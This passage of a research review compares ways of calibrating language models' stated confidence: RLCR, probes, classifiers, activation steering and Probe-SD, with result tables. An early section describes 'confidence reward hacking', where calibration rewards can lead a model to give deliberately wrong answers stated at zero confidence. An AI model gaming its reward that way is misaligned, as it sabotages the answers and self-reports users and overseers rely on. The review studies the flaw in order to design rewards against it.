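$$p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right] - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The best confidence to state is therefore $p$. When $p$ is 0.7, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while stating 95% earns 0.43 and stating 50% earns 0.45. A model that states $p$ earns $p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

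Rewarding a model for calibration can encourage it to give wrong answers. With the Brier term alone, a model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being correct earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is −0.21 when $p$ is 0.7. It could earn 0 by writing something certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and found that it can happen on ordinary datasets. Adding the correctness reward prevents it only if the Brier term has a weight of at most 1.

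A logarithmic penalty is unsafe even with the correctness reward, because it can favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns $1 + \ln c$ and a wrong one $\ln(1-c)$, where $c$ is the stated confidence. On a question with a 10% chance of success, an honest attempt with 10% confidence earns −0.23 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence earns about 0.

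Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, nevertheless use a logarithmic reward, $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. This reward too is highest on average when $c$ equals $p$. They avoid the problem by having the model answer first and training only the confidence it states afterwards, so the model gains nothing by changing its answer. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%. Unlike RLCR, this training can't improve the reasoning behind the answer.

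### Trained reports against probes and classifiers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and, in a separate run, on 15,000 mathematics problems. They had removed the documents needed to answer some of the HotpotQA questions. RLCR trains the model to reason, answer, write a short analysis of its uncertainty and then give its confidence as a number.

They compared this with three scores for the answers of a model trained on correctness alone. One came from a linear probe on that model's last layer, and the other two came from classifiers that read the question and the response. Each classifier was a separate, fully fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-7B. One used the logarithmic penalty and the other the squared error. The table shows AUROC. The out-of-domain columns are averages over six datasets for HotpotQA training and five for mathematics training.

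| Score | HotpotQA | Out of domain | Mathematics | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Classifier, logarithmic penalty | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Classifier, squared error | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| RLCR after a warm-up | – | – | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The trained report beat the linear probe everywhere and the classifiers everywhere except on in-domain mathematics. There it matched the classifiers only after a warm-up in which the model imitated 500 uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The warm-up improved the model's confidence scores but lowered its out-of-domain accuracy to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. On HotpotQA, the plain token probability of the answer had a higher AUROC than any of the trained scores, at 0.72, but a poor ECE of 0.36.

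Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA, and 0.09 when told to skip the analysis. Asking the ordinary model for an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. On new datasets the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.21, so a reader still couldn't treat its percentages there as its actual chance of being right.

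Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA to rate its answers from 0 to 10, and compared its ratings with a probe of the kind Azaria and Mitchell introduced. CommonsenseQA, which has everyday multiple-choice questions, and MedQA, which has medical ones, were out of domain.

| Dataset | AUROC: probe | trained report | ECE: probe | trained report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.817 | 0.859 | 0.019 | 0.023 |
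| CommonsenseQA | 0.537 | 0.639 | 0.482 | 0.293 |
| MedQA | 0.551 | 0.665 | 0.210 | 0.115 |

On familiar questions, the trained report ranked answers a little better than the probe, and the two were about equally well calibrated. On new questions, the probe was barely above chance. Ranking results were similar for four other models on TriviaQA, except that the probe matched the report for Gemma 2 9B (0.869 against 0.865). The probe was better calibrated for all four.

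The two methods did not score exactly the same answers in either comparison. This matters little where the two sets of answers were similarly accurate, as they were for Damani and colleagues. But with Qwen2.5-3B, one of the four extra models, 25% of the answers scored by the probe were right, compared with 42% of those scored by the trained report. The trained report's large lead there, 0.907 against 0.798, could be partly because the right and wrong answers in its set were easier to tell apart.

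### The overfitting reply

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, think that the classifiers lost because they were trained for too long. A classifier with billions of adjustable weights can memorize which training answers were right, so that its penalty on those answers keeps falling while its judgement of new answers gets worse.

They showed this with a classifier built from a whole language model, much like those of Damani and colleagues. It reads the question and the response, and a linear layer turns the last token's activation into a score. As they kept training it on HotpotQA, its Brier score on the training answers kept improving. On new HotpotQA answers the score improved and then worsened, and on other datasets it worsened from 0.184 to 0.258. RLCR scored 0.204 on those datasets in their own re-run, so whether the classifier or the report did better there depended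 on how long the classifier was trained.

Xu and colleagues settled on a short, fixed amount of training and compared the result with RLCR on two models. The table shows AUROC.

| Model and training data | In domain: RLCR | classifier | Out of domain: RLCR | classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.596 | 0.757 | 0.646 | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.625 | 0.862 | 0.600 | 0.684 |
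| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 0.603 | 0.772 | 0.674 | 0.746 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 0.570 | 0.789 | 0.616 | 0.616 |

The first row gives the paper's headline leads of 0.161 in domain and 0.078 out of domain. The in-domain leads are large in every row, but out of domain the classifier only ties with RLCR in the last row, where RLCR has the better Brier score (0.219 against 0.235) and ECE (0.179 against 0.216).

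Overfitting convincingly explains why the earlier classifiers transferred poorly, but it explains less about the in-domain gap, because the trained reports also did worse in this study. RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA for Damani and colleagues, who used an older and slightly smaller model, but only 0.596 here. Against 0.69, the classifier's lead would be about 0.07, although a comparison across different models is rough. When Xu and colleagues trained RLCR for longer on HotpotQA, its out-of-domain AUROC rose to 0.690, which cut the classifier's lead there to 0.034. Longer training on mathematics lowered RLCR's out-of-domain AUROC to 0.536. Xu and colleagues didn't try the warm-up that had brought RLCR level with the classifiers on mathematics. Trained reports seem to be sensitive to the details of their training, as classifiers are, and nobody has yet tuned both with equal care.

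Xu and colleagues' result doesn't show that the probe keeps its lead either. A probe can succeed only if the unchanged activations already separate right answers from wrong ones, but training their classifier changes the activations that its last layer reads. Its success shows that a model of this size can learn to judge another model's reasoning and answers. Xu and colleagues conclude that internal representations contain richer signals of confidence than words do, but their experiment can't distinguish a signal that was already there from a skill that the second model acquired in training.

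The distinction may not matter to someone who only needs to catch errors. The second model takes extra memory but adds little time, because it scores a response in one pass instead of writing an analysis.

Xu and colleagues then used the classifier to improve the answers it judges, in a method they call IPoET (Iterative Policy-Estimator Training):

1. Train the answering model on correctness alone, and fit the classifier on its marked answers.
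2. Freeze the classifier. Train the answering model further with the reward $z - (s-z)^2$, where $s$ is the classifier's score, plus a reward for keeping to the format.
3. Freeze the answering model. Sample new answers from it, mark them, and update the classifier.

Step 2 uses RLCR's reward, with the classifier's score in place of the stated confidence. It rewards the model for being right and for writing responses that the classifier can correctly judge as right or wrong. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, this raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.800 in domain and from 0.724 to 0.738 out of domain. Step 2 alone improved the ranking, so the model's responses had become easier to judge. Repeating steps 2 and 3 added almost nothing. Updating both models at once instead of in turn gave an in-domain AUROC of 0.773 and less accurate answers.

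The answering model in IPoET never states a confidence, but this doesn't seem to hurt the classifier. The classifier's AUROC was 0.753 on HotpotQA and 0.828 on mathematics when Xu and colleagues gave it RLCR responses, which include the written analysis of uncertainty, and 0.757 and 0.862 when they gave it ordinary responses. The analysis apparently gave the classifier no useful information beyond what was already in the reasoning and answer.

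### What unchanged activations can still do

By 2024, classifiers on unchanged activations were known to be weak. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of classifier on the same set of about 20,000 marked answers from Llama 2 and Mistral models. The first was a small neural network on the last layer of the unchanged model. The other two also trained the model itself using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns small additions to them. One of these added the neural network on top, and the other asked the model in words whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "yes".

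The network trained on unchanged activations did well enough on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, but not when the model had to write its own answers. It also transferred poorly from multiple-choice questions to written answers. The version that asked in words did better on written answers after training only on multiple-choice questions than the network did after training on written answers. Training on 1,000 graded answers was almost as useful as training on 20,000.

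These results probably understate how well probes can do. Kapoor and colleagues and Damani and colleagues both used probes that read the last layer, while Xi and colleagues' probe read a layer nearer the middle and transferred well to two new factual datasets. It would be more informative to compare a probe of that quality with a well-trained report. The closest comparison is a small experiment that initially went wrong.

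Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The target confidence for training ranged from 5% when none of the ten answers was right to 95% when all were. Cacioli preregistered the procedure, including a rule to train only on questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn to repeat errors.

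That rule ruined the experiment because the model almost always got a question right ten times or not at all. Dropping the failures left 1,107 questions with nearly identical targets of 95%, and the trained model gave 95% for nearly every question. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the registered plan was to stop at that point.

As an exploratory repair, Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets reached only 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format. But the repaired model almost always reported a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it reported 5% and 77% of the time when it reported 95%. Its accuracy on the questions also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%.

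Linear probes on the original Gemma model, fitted on the same 2,000 questions, reached 0.805 at the position Cacioli chose as the main one and 0.837 at the best of six positions, which was in the middle layer. The probes therefore kept their lead over the trained report, by 0.03 to 0.06. The test used one small model and a crude training recipe, and the trained model's answers had changed, so the result mainly shows that a decent probe can still beat a trained report.

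### What the training teaches

A model can get a good confidence score by learning which topics it tends to get wrong. To measure how much this contributes, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in their training data with wrong ones but kept the original correctness labels. The labels no longer depended on the answers shown, so the classifier could only learn which questions the model tended to get wrong. It did about as well as the network on unchanged activations, but clearly worse than the same classifier trained on the real answers. That training therefore also teaches the classifier something about whether an answer fits its question.

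A model trained to predict its own errors need not be using self-knowledge. Mistral 7B learned to predict the errors of Llama 2 7B better than Llama 2 7B learned to predict its own. Ashuach and colleagues likewise found, when comparing probes, that another capable model was at least as good a source of information about a model's errors.

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried to separate accuracy from consistency. They used LoRA to train ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would put on the right option. A linear layer at the end of each retrained model produced the prediction, so it is built more like the classifier of Xu and colleagues than like a confidence stated in words.

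They define consistency by how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

$$\mathrm{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, and $M$ is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favored option is right. Its accuracy, in the sense used here, is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

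Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73 on topics absent from the training data. But whether the prediction correlated more strongly with accuracy or with consistency depended on the dataset. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, its correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, it was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

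Yax and colleagues explain this by the distance between training and test questions. Their arithmetic topics resemble one another, while ophthalmology has little in common with the other medical topics. After training on arithmetic, models' predictions tracked accuracy on new arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Within datasets, predictions were also closer to consistency when questions were less like the training questions. Consistency tracking appeared earlier in training than accuracy tracking. When they moved the linear layer to the middle of the model, consistency tracking remained but accuracy tracking largely disappeared.

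Consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy when a model knows a subject well, because most of the answers it gives consistently are right. It fails when the model is confidently wrong. On the medical questions, the trained prediction badly overestimated the model's chance of being right on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never fell below the 25% expected from guessing. So on unfamiliar questions, correctness training doesn't remove the weakness that Kumaran found in untrained reports and Xi and colleagues found in a probe. These models made their predictions before answering and without reasoning, so training a model to check its finished reasoning might work better.

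*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of the same kind of transfer. It trains models to say whether they know the answer to a trivia question, and has them answer the question in a separate conversation. Its method, ESMA, adds a little random noise to the weights of many copies of the model, tests each copy on both tasks, and shifts the original towards the copies that did best.

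A copy earns one point for a right answer and another for a "yes" or "no" that matches the outcome. If its chance of answering correctly is $p$, saying "yes" earns $2p$ on average and saying "no" earns 1, so it should say "yes" when $p$ exceeds one half. It gains nothing by failing deliberately, because right and wrong answers both earn one point in total when it says "no".

For Qwen2.5-3B, AUROC rose from 0.601 to about 0.75, and the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions ended at about the same level. These figures are based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so they are closer to P(True) than to a written percentage. The models also became better at saying "I don't know" when given a prompt that wasn't used in training. Park and colleagues did not compare the models with a probe.

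They also tested whether the models merely recognized familiar subjects. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B a set of invented facts, then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia. They measured discrimination with $d'$, which compares how often the model says "yes" when it is right with how often it says "yes" when it is wrong, and is zero when the two rates are equal. On the invented facts, $d'$ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, even though the model had not practiced judging them. This rules out familiarity from the model's original training, but teaching the facts also made the questions about them familiar, and the model may have learned to rely on that familiarity.

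Training on decisions can also improve stated confidence. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to either answer a question or delegate it, using labels that contained no confidence numbers. Afterwards, the model's stated confidence tracked its uncertainty among the answer options more closely. The study measured that uncertainty in a separate run where the model only answered the questions. As in the consistency results, stated confidence therefore became a better guide to how settled the answer was, but not necessarily to whether it was right.

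The same study found that training brought the direction for stated confidence closer to the direction for answer certainty. It also found that changing the activations along relevant directions changed the stated confidence but had little effect on accuracy. This is part of the evidence that was missing for untrained models. It shows that training can connect an internal signal to the reported number, but that signal is certainty, and nobody has yet run the corresponding test with a direction for correctness.

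## Can a probe's score be used to correct or train what the model says?

Researchers have used a probe's score both to adjust the confidence a model states as it runs and to train the model to state better confidence by itself. Both approaches greatly improve the calibration of stated confidence, and training can also make it nearly as good as the probe at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training is more useful because nobody needs the model's activations afterwards. The probe may not be essential, though, since training on whether answers were right or wrong did about as well in the one close comparison. Models trained on a probe's scores also remain too confident in mistakes they make consistently.

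### Steering the number towards the probe's estimate

Miao and Ungar built a pipeline in which a probe estimates the model's accuracy on each question and steering makes the model state that estimate. To find a vector that raises or lowers stated confidence, they asked the model to rate its confidence on the same question under eleven prompts. They told it to assume it was probably wrong in one prompt, encouraged it to trust its reasoning in others, and added no instruction in one. For each question, they averaged the activations for the runs where the model stated more than 75% confidence and subtracted the average for the runs where it stated less than 25%. They then averaged these differences over many questions.

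Each difference compares the same question under instructions that made the model's confidence high or low. The question's topic and difficulty cancel out, but the difference in instructions remains, so the vector may partly represent having been told to be cautious.

While the model writes its confidence, the pipeline changes the activation $h$ in one layer to

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\hat v$$

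where $\hat v$ is the vector, scaled to the typical length of an activation in that layer, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The table shows the average confidence that two of the models stated at different strengths, in percent.

| Steering strength | Mistral 7B on MATH | Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 23.1 | 45.5 |
| −0.50 | 51.4 | 53.0 |
| −0.25 | 57.2 | 55.5 |
| 0 | 64.7 | 60.6 |
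| 0.25 | 64.7 | 63.5 |
| 0.50 | 88.6 | 65.0 |
| 0.75 | 99.0 | 67.8 |

This relationship is a dose curve, and the pipeline uses it backwards:

1. A probe reads the activation at the end of a prompt that asks for a solution, before the model starts solving. It predicts how often the model will get the question right. Rescaling on separate questions corrects the probe's calibration.
2. Miao and Ungar try strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 on validation questions and record the average confidence the model states at each.
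3. For a new question, they take the probe's prediction as the target and look up the strength that gives this confidence on average.
4. In a separate run, they ask the model only for its confidence, steer it with that strength 50 times, and average the 50 numbers.

For example, suppose the probe predicts that Mistral will solve a problem 54% of the time. In the table, 54% lies between the values for strengths of −0.50 and −0.25, and a straight line between them gives a strength of about −0.39. The lookup works only if the target is within the curve's range. On TriviaQA, no strength in the table would make Qwen2.5-7B state 30% or 90% on average.

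Miao and Ungar tested the whole pipeline on problems from the MATH dataset. For each question, they compared the model's average stated confidence with its success rate over 50 attempts. The average gap in the table is the mean absolute difference between the two.

| Model | ECE before | ECE steered | Average gap before | Average gap steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.202 | 0.105 |
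| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.400 | 0.093 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6. The confidence was still off by about 10 percentage points on a typical question. ECE doesn't fully reflect this because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin.

This calibration requires access to the activations for every question and a separate run of 50 samples to get the confidence. The run has to be separate because steering a model while it was also solving the problem made its answers worse. The probe reads the question before the model solves it, so the final number can't reflect how the solution went. Kale found that probes were usually better calibrated when they read activations from after the answer.

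It is also unclear how well the calibration transfers. A steering vector built only from MATH problems moved stated confidence on three other datasets, strongly for Llama and Mistral but by only about 10 points for Qwen. Vectors from the original models also worked on versions trained to follow instructions. But these tests measured only whether stated confidence moved. They did not test whether the probe and the dose curve, which the full pipeline also depends on, transfer.

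### Is a steered number still the model's report?

When the model is steered to state a number, the probe determines which number it writes. If someone replaced the probe's predictions with random percentages, steering with the same dose curve would make the model state those instead. The number contains information from the model's activations, but an outside program transfers that information to the text.

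A steered number is therefore more like a display of the probe's score than a report by the model. Miao and Ungar didn't compare its accuracy with that of the probe's rescaled prediction, which steering is meant to reproduce. Anyone who can steer the model could instead print that prediction next to the answer, which would take much less work and probably be no less accurate. Steering is more valuable as an experiment, because it shows that a direction in the activations controls the stated number.

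### Correcting only the answers the probe distrusts

*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe more selectively. Its method, probe-conditioned head intervention, acts on the model only when the probe predicts that a confident answer is wrong. The method was tested on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, which solved mathematics problems and then wrote "yes" or "no" to say whether they were confident. Qwen wrote "yes" for 97.5% of its answers.

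The probe reads a middle layer after the model has answered but before it writes "yes" or "no". If the probe's score $s$ is at least 0.5, the method rescales the output $z$ of each attention head in the next four layers:

$$z' = \bigl(1 + (g-1)\,s\bigr)\,z$$

Each head has its own learned coefficient $g$. With a coefficient of 0 and a probe score of 0.8, a head keeps 20% of its output. A coefficient of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and training pushes coefficients toward 1 to keep the intervention small. Training also lowers the model's preference for "yes" on wrong answers and penalizes large drops in that preference on right answers.

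| Model and method | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers changed from "yes" to "no" | Right answers changed from "yes" to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unchanged | 0.219 | 0.665 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, plain steering | 0.219 | 0.667 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, at the last token before "yes" or "no" | 0.117 | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, at the five tokens before that | 0.092 | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
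| Gemma 3 4B, unchanged | 0.263 | 0.768 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B, at the last token before "yes" or "no" | 0.169 | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |

Unlike rescaling, this improves discrimination, because the probe adds information about which answers are wrong. Intervening at the five earlier tokens withdrew confidence from fewer wrong answers but also damaged fewer right ones. In Gemma, where the probe was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, the same intervention changed only 9.5% of the wrong answers.

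Plain steering barely worked here, although it changed stated percentages a lot for Miao and Ungar, who used a quite different steering vector. Li, Zhang and colleagues took the average activation for wrong answers marked "no" and subtracted the average for wrong answers marked "yes". Qwen hardly ever wrote "no", so they had few examples for the "no" average, and the failure is weak evidence about whether a better vector would work. They also didn't report how well the probe's own score would have worked as the confidence, so it is as unclear as it was for steering whether changing the model's output is better than reading the probe.

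### Training the model on the probe's score

In *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, Cacioli (2026) fits a linear probe to a model's activations and trains the model to state the probe's scores as its confidence. If the probe scores an answer at 0.7, the model learns to state about 70% confidence in it. After training, the model can do this without a separate program running the probe.

The training uses LoRA, in which the small addition to each chosen weight matrix is the product of two others:

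$$W' = W + BA$$

$W$ is the original matrix, and $B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices that training adjusts. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, together they hold about 65,000, or 0.4% as many. Such an update can redirect information in the model but has limited room to store new facts. Cacioli applied this kind of update to the MLP blocks and to two of the matrices in each attention layer. One, the key matrix, helps determine which tokens later tokens draw on. The other writes the result back into the activation.

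Cacioli tested eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on trivia, school mathematics and science questions. Before training, the models stated 95 to 99% confidence on average. The probes had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 for every model except Qwen 72B. After training, the stated confidence of the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters recovered 91 to 115% of the probe's discrimination. The average AUROC over six training runs per model was 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B.

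A model trained on a probe's scores can do better than the probe. The probe takes a weighted sum of one activation vector, while the model can combine information across many tokens and layers. Scores from 0 to 1 are also finer-grained than right-or-wrong labels.

The training was less successful at 70 billion parameters, where it took two stages and closed 66% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.797. Cacioli measured this from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible confidence numbers, not from the number it wrote.

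The difference matters because a written number discards much of the information in those probabilities. Suppose a model gives "95" a probability of 60% and "40" a probability of 40% for one answer, and 95% and 5% for another. If it always writes the more likely number, it writes "95" both times, and the two answers tie. The probability-weighted average is 73 for the first answer and about 92 for the second, so the second ranks clearly higher.

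Cacioli found that the probabilities were informative where the written number failed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their AUROC was 0.862, higher than the probe's. A person who sees only the text can't use the probabilities, so the result for the largest models falls somewhat short of getting that information into the text.

The discrimination carried over to new factual datasets, with AUROCs of 0.757 on Natural Questions and 0.834 on PopQA. Good calibration required an extra step. Cacioli used Platt scaling, which fits a curve $\sigma(as+b)$ from the confidence $s$ to the observed success rate, and got an ECE of 0.042. Fitting the curve requires answers marked right or wrong.

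### Does the training repair a broken route?

Cacioli interprets the original models' failure as a routing problem, in which the model contains a good estimate of correctness but little of it reaches the token where the model writes its confidence. The main evidence comes from patching, which moves activations from one run to another. Patching at the confidence token changed the confidence, while patching in the middle of the question did no better than chance. Patching at the confidence token worked in both directions (91% one way and 89% the other), and the effect grew steadily from layer to layer. 83% of answers stayed the same, which suggests that patching mostly affected confidence, although about one answer in six did change.

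This evidence is consistent with a routing problem but doesn't establish one. The model turns the activation at the confidence token into a number, so replacing that activation should change the number in almost any model. Kumaran and colleagues saw this in Gemma 3 27B without further training. When they hid the model's answer, its confidence fell, and patching the last token before the confidence restored nearly all of the loss. Patching there shows where the information arrives, but not whether training got the model to use an existing path or taught it to compute a new estimate. Cacioli also acknowledges that the experiments don't trace the effect to specific components.

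*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* presents the routing idea as a hypothesis with predictions, including that a model's self-evaluation should already track its uncertainty before any special training. But its evidence is about certainty among the answer options, not correctness. The decisive test for correctness would still be to remove the original correctness directions from a model trained with Cacioli's method.

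### Rewriting the model's own responses

Xi and colleagues use the probe to edit training examples. Their method, probe-guided self-distillation or Probe-SD, teaches a model from its own reasoning and answers after replacing the confidence it stated. For Qwen3-14B, it works as follows:

1. Sample 20 responses to each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions, at a high temperature so that they vary.
2. Score each response with the probe, which reads the activation just before the answer, and convert the score to a whole number from 1 to 100.
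3. Replace the stated confidence with this number, both at the end of the response and wherever the reasoning mentions it. Leave everything else alone.
4. Filter the responses. Start with those whose scores are closest to the question's average, reject any with several or conflicting confidence numbers, and have another language model rate how well the wording fits the new number. Keep the first response with a perfect rating.
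5. Take 10,000 of the kept responses and fine-tune the base model on them. The base model is the version that has learned to predict text but has not yet had the later training in reasoning and following instructions.

In one example, Qwen3-14B was asked which UK city was the first European City of Culture, in 1990. It answered York, added that it wasn't 100% sure, and put its confidence at around 85%. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe scored the response at about 0.66, so Xi and colleagues changed 85 to 66 in both places the number appeared. They kept the wrong answer and the remark about not being sure, which is more consistent with 66% confidence than with 85%.

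The edit lowers the model's confidence in York without labelling the answer wrong, and edits can lower confidence in right answers too. For example, when asked which New York landmark is known as "The Crossroads of the World", the model correctly answered Times Square with 95% confidence, and the edit lowered this to 73%. From thousands of such edits, the model can learn which questions and lines of reasoning deserve less confidence.

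The filter in step 4 can distort the training set. With Ministral-3-8B, only about 19% of the responses that the probe scored below 0.2 passed, because the model's uncertain reasoning tends to be long and mention several confidence levels. The kept responses were therefore more confident than the full set. Xi and colleagues partly corrected this by balancing the final sample, which lowered the average ECE over four datasets from 0.123 to 0.105.

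They also trained models on the same kind of data but replaced the probe's score with other numbers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. The out-of-domain columns are averages over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA.

| Source of the stated confidence | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | Out-of-domain ECE | Out-of-domain AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
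| Training without changing the numbers | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Training on observed accuracy | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Training on answer frequency | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe-SD with question-level labels | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| The probe itself, on the original model | 0.014 | 0.948 | 0.062 | 0.795 |

The improvement in calibration comes from changing the numbers, since training on the same kind of responses with their original numbers barely helped. Xi and colleagues also gave the confidence tokens three times the normal weight during training, because a long response contains only a few of them. Without the extra weight, Probe-SD had an out-of-domain ECE of 0.129.

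The question-level version gives each response the average probe score of all 20 responses to its question. This suits the probe, which is much better at detecting questions the model tends to get wrong than at detecting individual wrong answers. For Ministral-3-8B, averaging the scores lowered out-of-domain ECE from 0.140 to 0.089. The ECE before any training was 0.634.

Accuracy on TriviaQA rose slightly for Qwen3-14B, from 72.9% to 74.9%. The gain comes from starting with the base model, which more often recalled the right answer somewhere in its reasoning. Training with the original confidences gave 74.7%, so the new confidences don't explain the gain.

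The trained models' confidences also became more coherent. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B about several mutually exclusive answers to the same question, whose confidences should total at most 100%. The total averaged 229% for the original model and 138% after Probe-SD.

On these factual datasets, Qwen3-14B's trained report did somewhat worse than the probe, but it did better on two other tests. After Xi and colleagues repeated the procedure with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the report's ECE on the harder MMLU-Pro was 0.058, compared with 0.089 for the probe. The difference was much larger on the competition problems of MATH-500, where the TriviaQA probe had an ECE of 0.398 and the model trained on its scores had 0.053, although that training included no mathematics. Their AUROCs were similar (0.864 for the probe and 0.872 for the model). Perhaps a model that reasons about its confidence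 in text can adjust to an unfamiliar kind of question in a way that a fixed formula can't, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Why the less accurate label teaches better

The model learned better calibration from the average probe score than from observed accuracy, which is the share of its answers to a question that were right. This is surprising because observed accuracy directly measures what the confidence is supposed to express, and it was also the more accurate label. Xi and colleagues checked both labels against held-out answers. With ten answers per question, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.077 for observed accuracy and 0.187 for the average probe score.

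To find out why, they separated the order in which a label ranks the training responses from the values it assigns. They kept one label's ranking but replaced its values with the other label's, matched by rank.

| Ranking from | Values from | TriviaQA ECE | Out-of-domain ECE | Out-of-domain AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | Observed accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.745 |
| Observed accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.751 |
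| Probe | Observed accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.759 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

The probe's values are less extreme. They improved calibration only on TriviaQA when combined with the ranking from observed accuracy, but they also improved it on the other datasets when combined with the probe's own ranking. The probe's ranking without its values accounts for about 70% of the improvement in out-of-domain ECE.

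Xi and colleagues think the probe's ranking is easier to learn than observed accuracy. Suppose questions about two equally obscure medieval bishops produce similar activations in a model, but it always answers one correctly and the other incorrectly. Observed accuracy labels them 100% and 0%. The model can fit these labels only by memorizing which bishop is which, and that won't help with a third bishop. The probe might give both questions 40% because their activations are similar. This estimate is less accurate for both questions, but the model can learn something from it that applies to other bishops.

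Two results support this explanation. After training, the models reproduced the probe-ranked labels more closely than the accuracy-ranked ones, even on the training questions. The benefit was concentrated on out-of-domain questions that the models almost never got right. On these, the model trained on observed accuracy stated 29% confidence on average, while the model trained on the same values reordered by the probe's ranking stated 18%. These questions made up 56% of the out-of-domain set and accounted for 92% of the difference in Brier score. Chance variation in the observed accuracies is unlikely to be the cause, because it is greatest for questions the model gets right about half the time, and those contributed nothing to the difference.

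The form of training may also contribute, because fine-tuning on text teaches a model to imitate its examples, including their variety. If similar questions are labeled 100 and 0, the model may learn to write each number some of the time instead of writing 50. On MMLU, when the model was asked the same question repeatedly, its answers varied more than twice as much after training on observed accuracy as after Probe-SD. But this variation alone wouldn't explain why its average confidence was too high on questions it couldn't answer.

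The learnability explanation remains tentative. The ranking experiments used only Qwen3-14B. The model that learns the labels starts from the base version, while the probe reads the later reasoning version, so the explanation assumes that the two versions represent questions in similar ways.

### Is the probe necessary?

ConfTuner, a method from Li and colleagues, is the best test of whether the training needs a probe, because it trains directly on right-or-wrong marks. When Xi and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, the model's out-of-domain ECE was 0.125, close to the 0.113 with Probe-SD, and its AUROC was higher (0.815 against 0.783).

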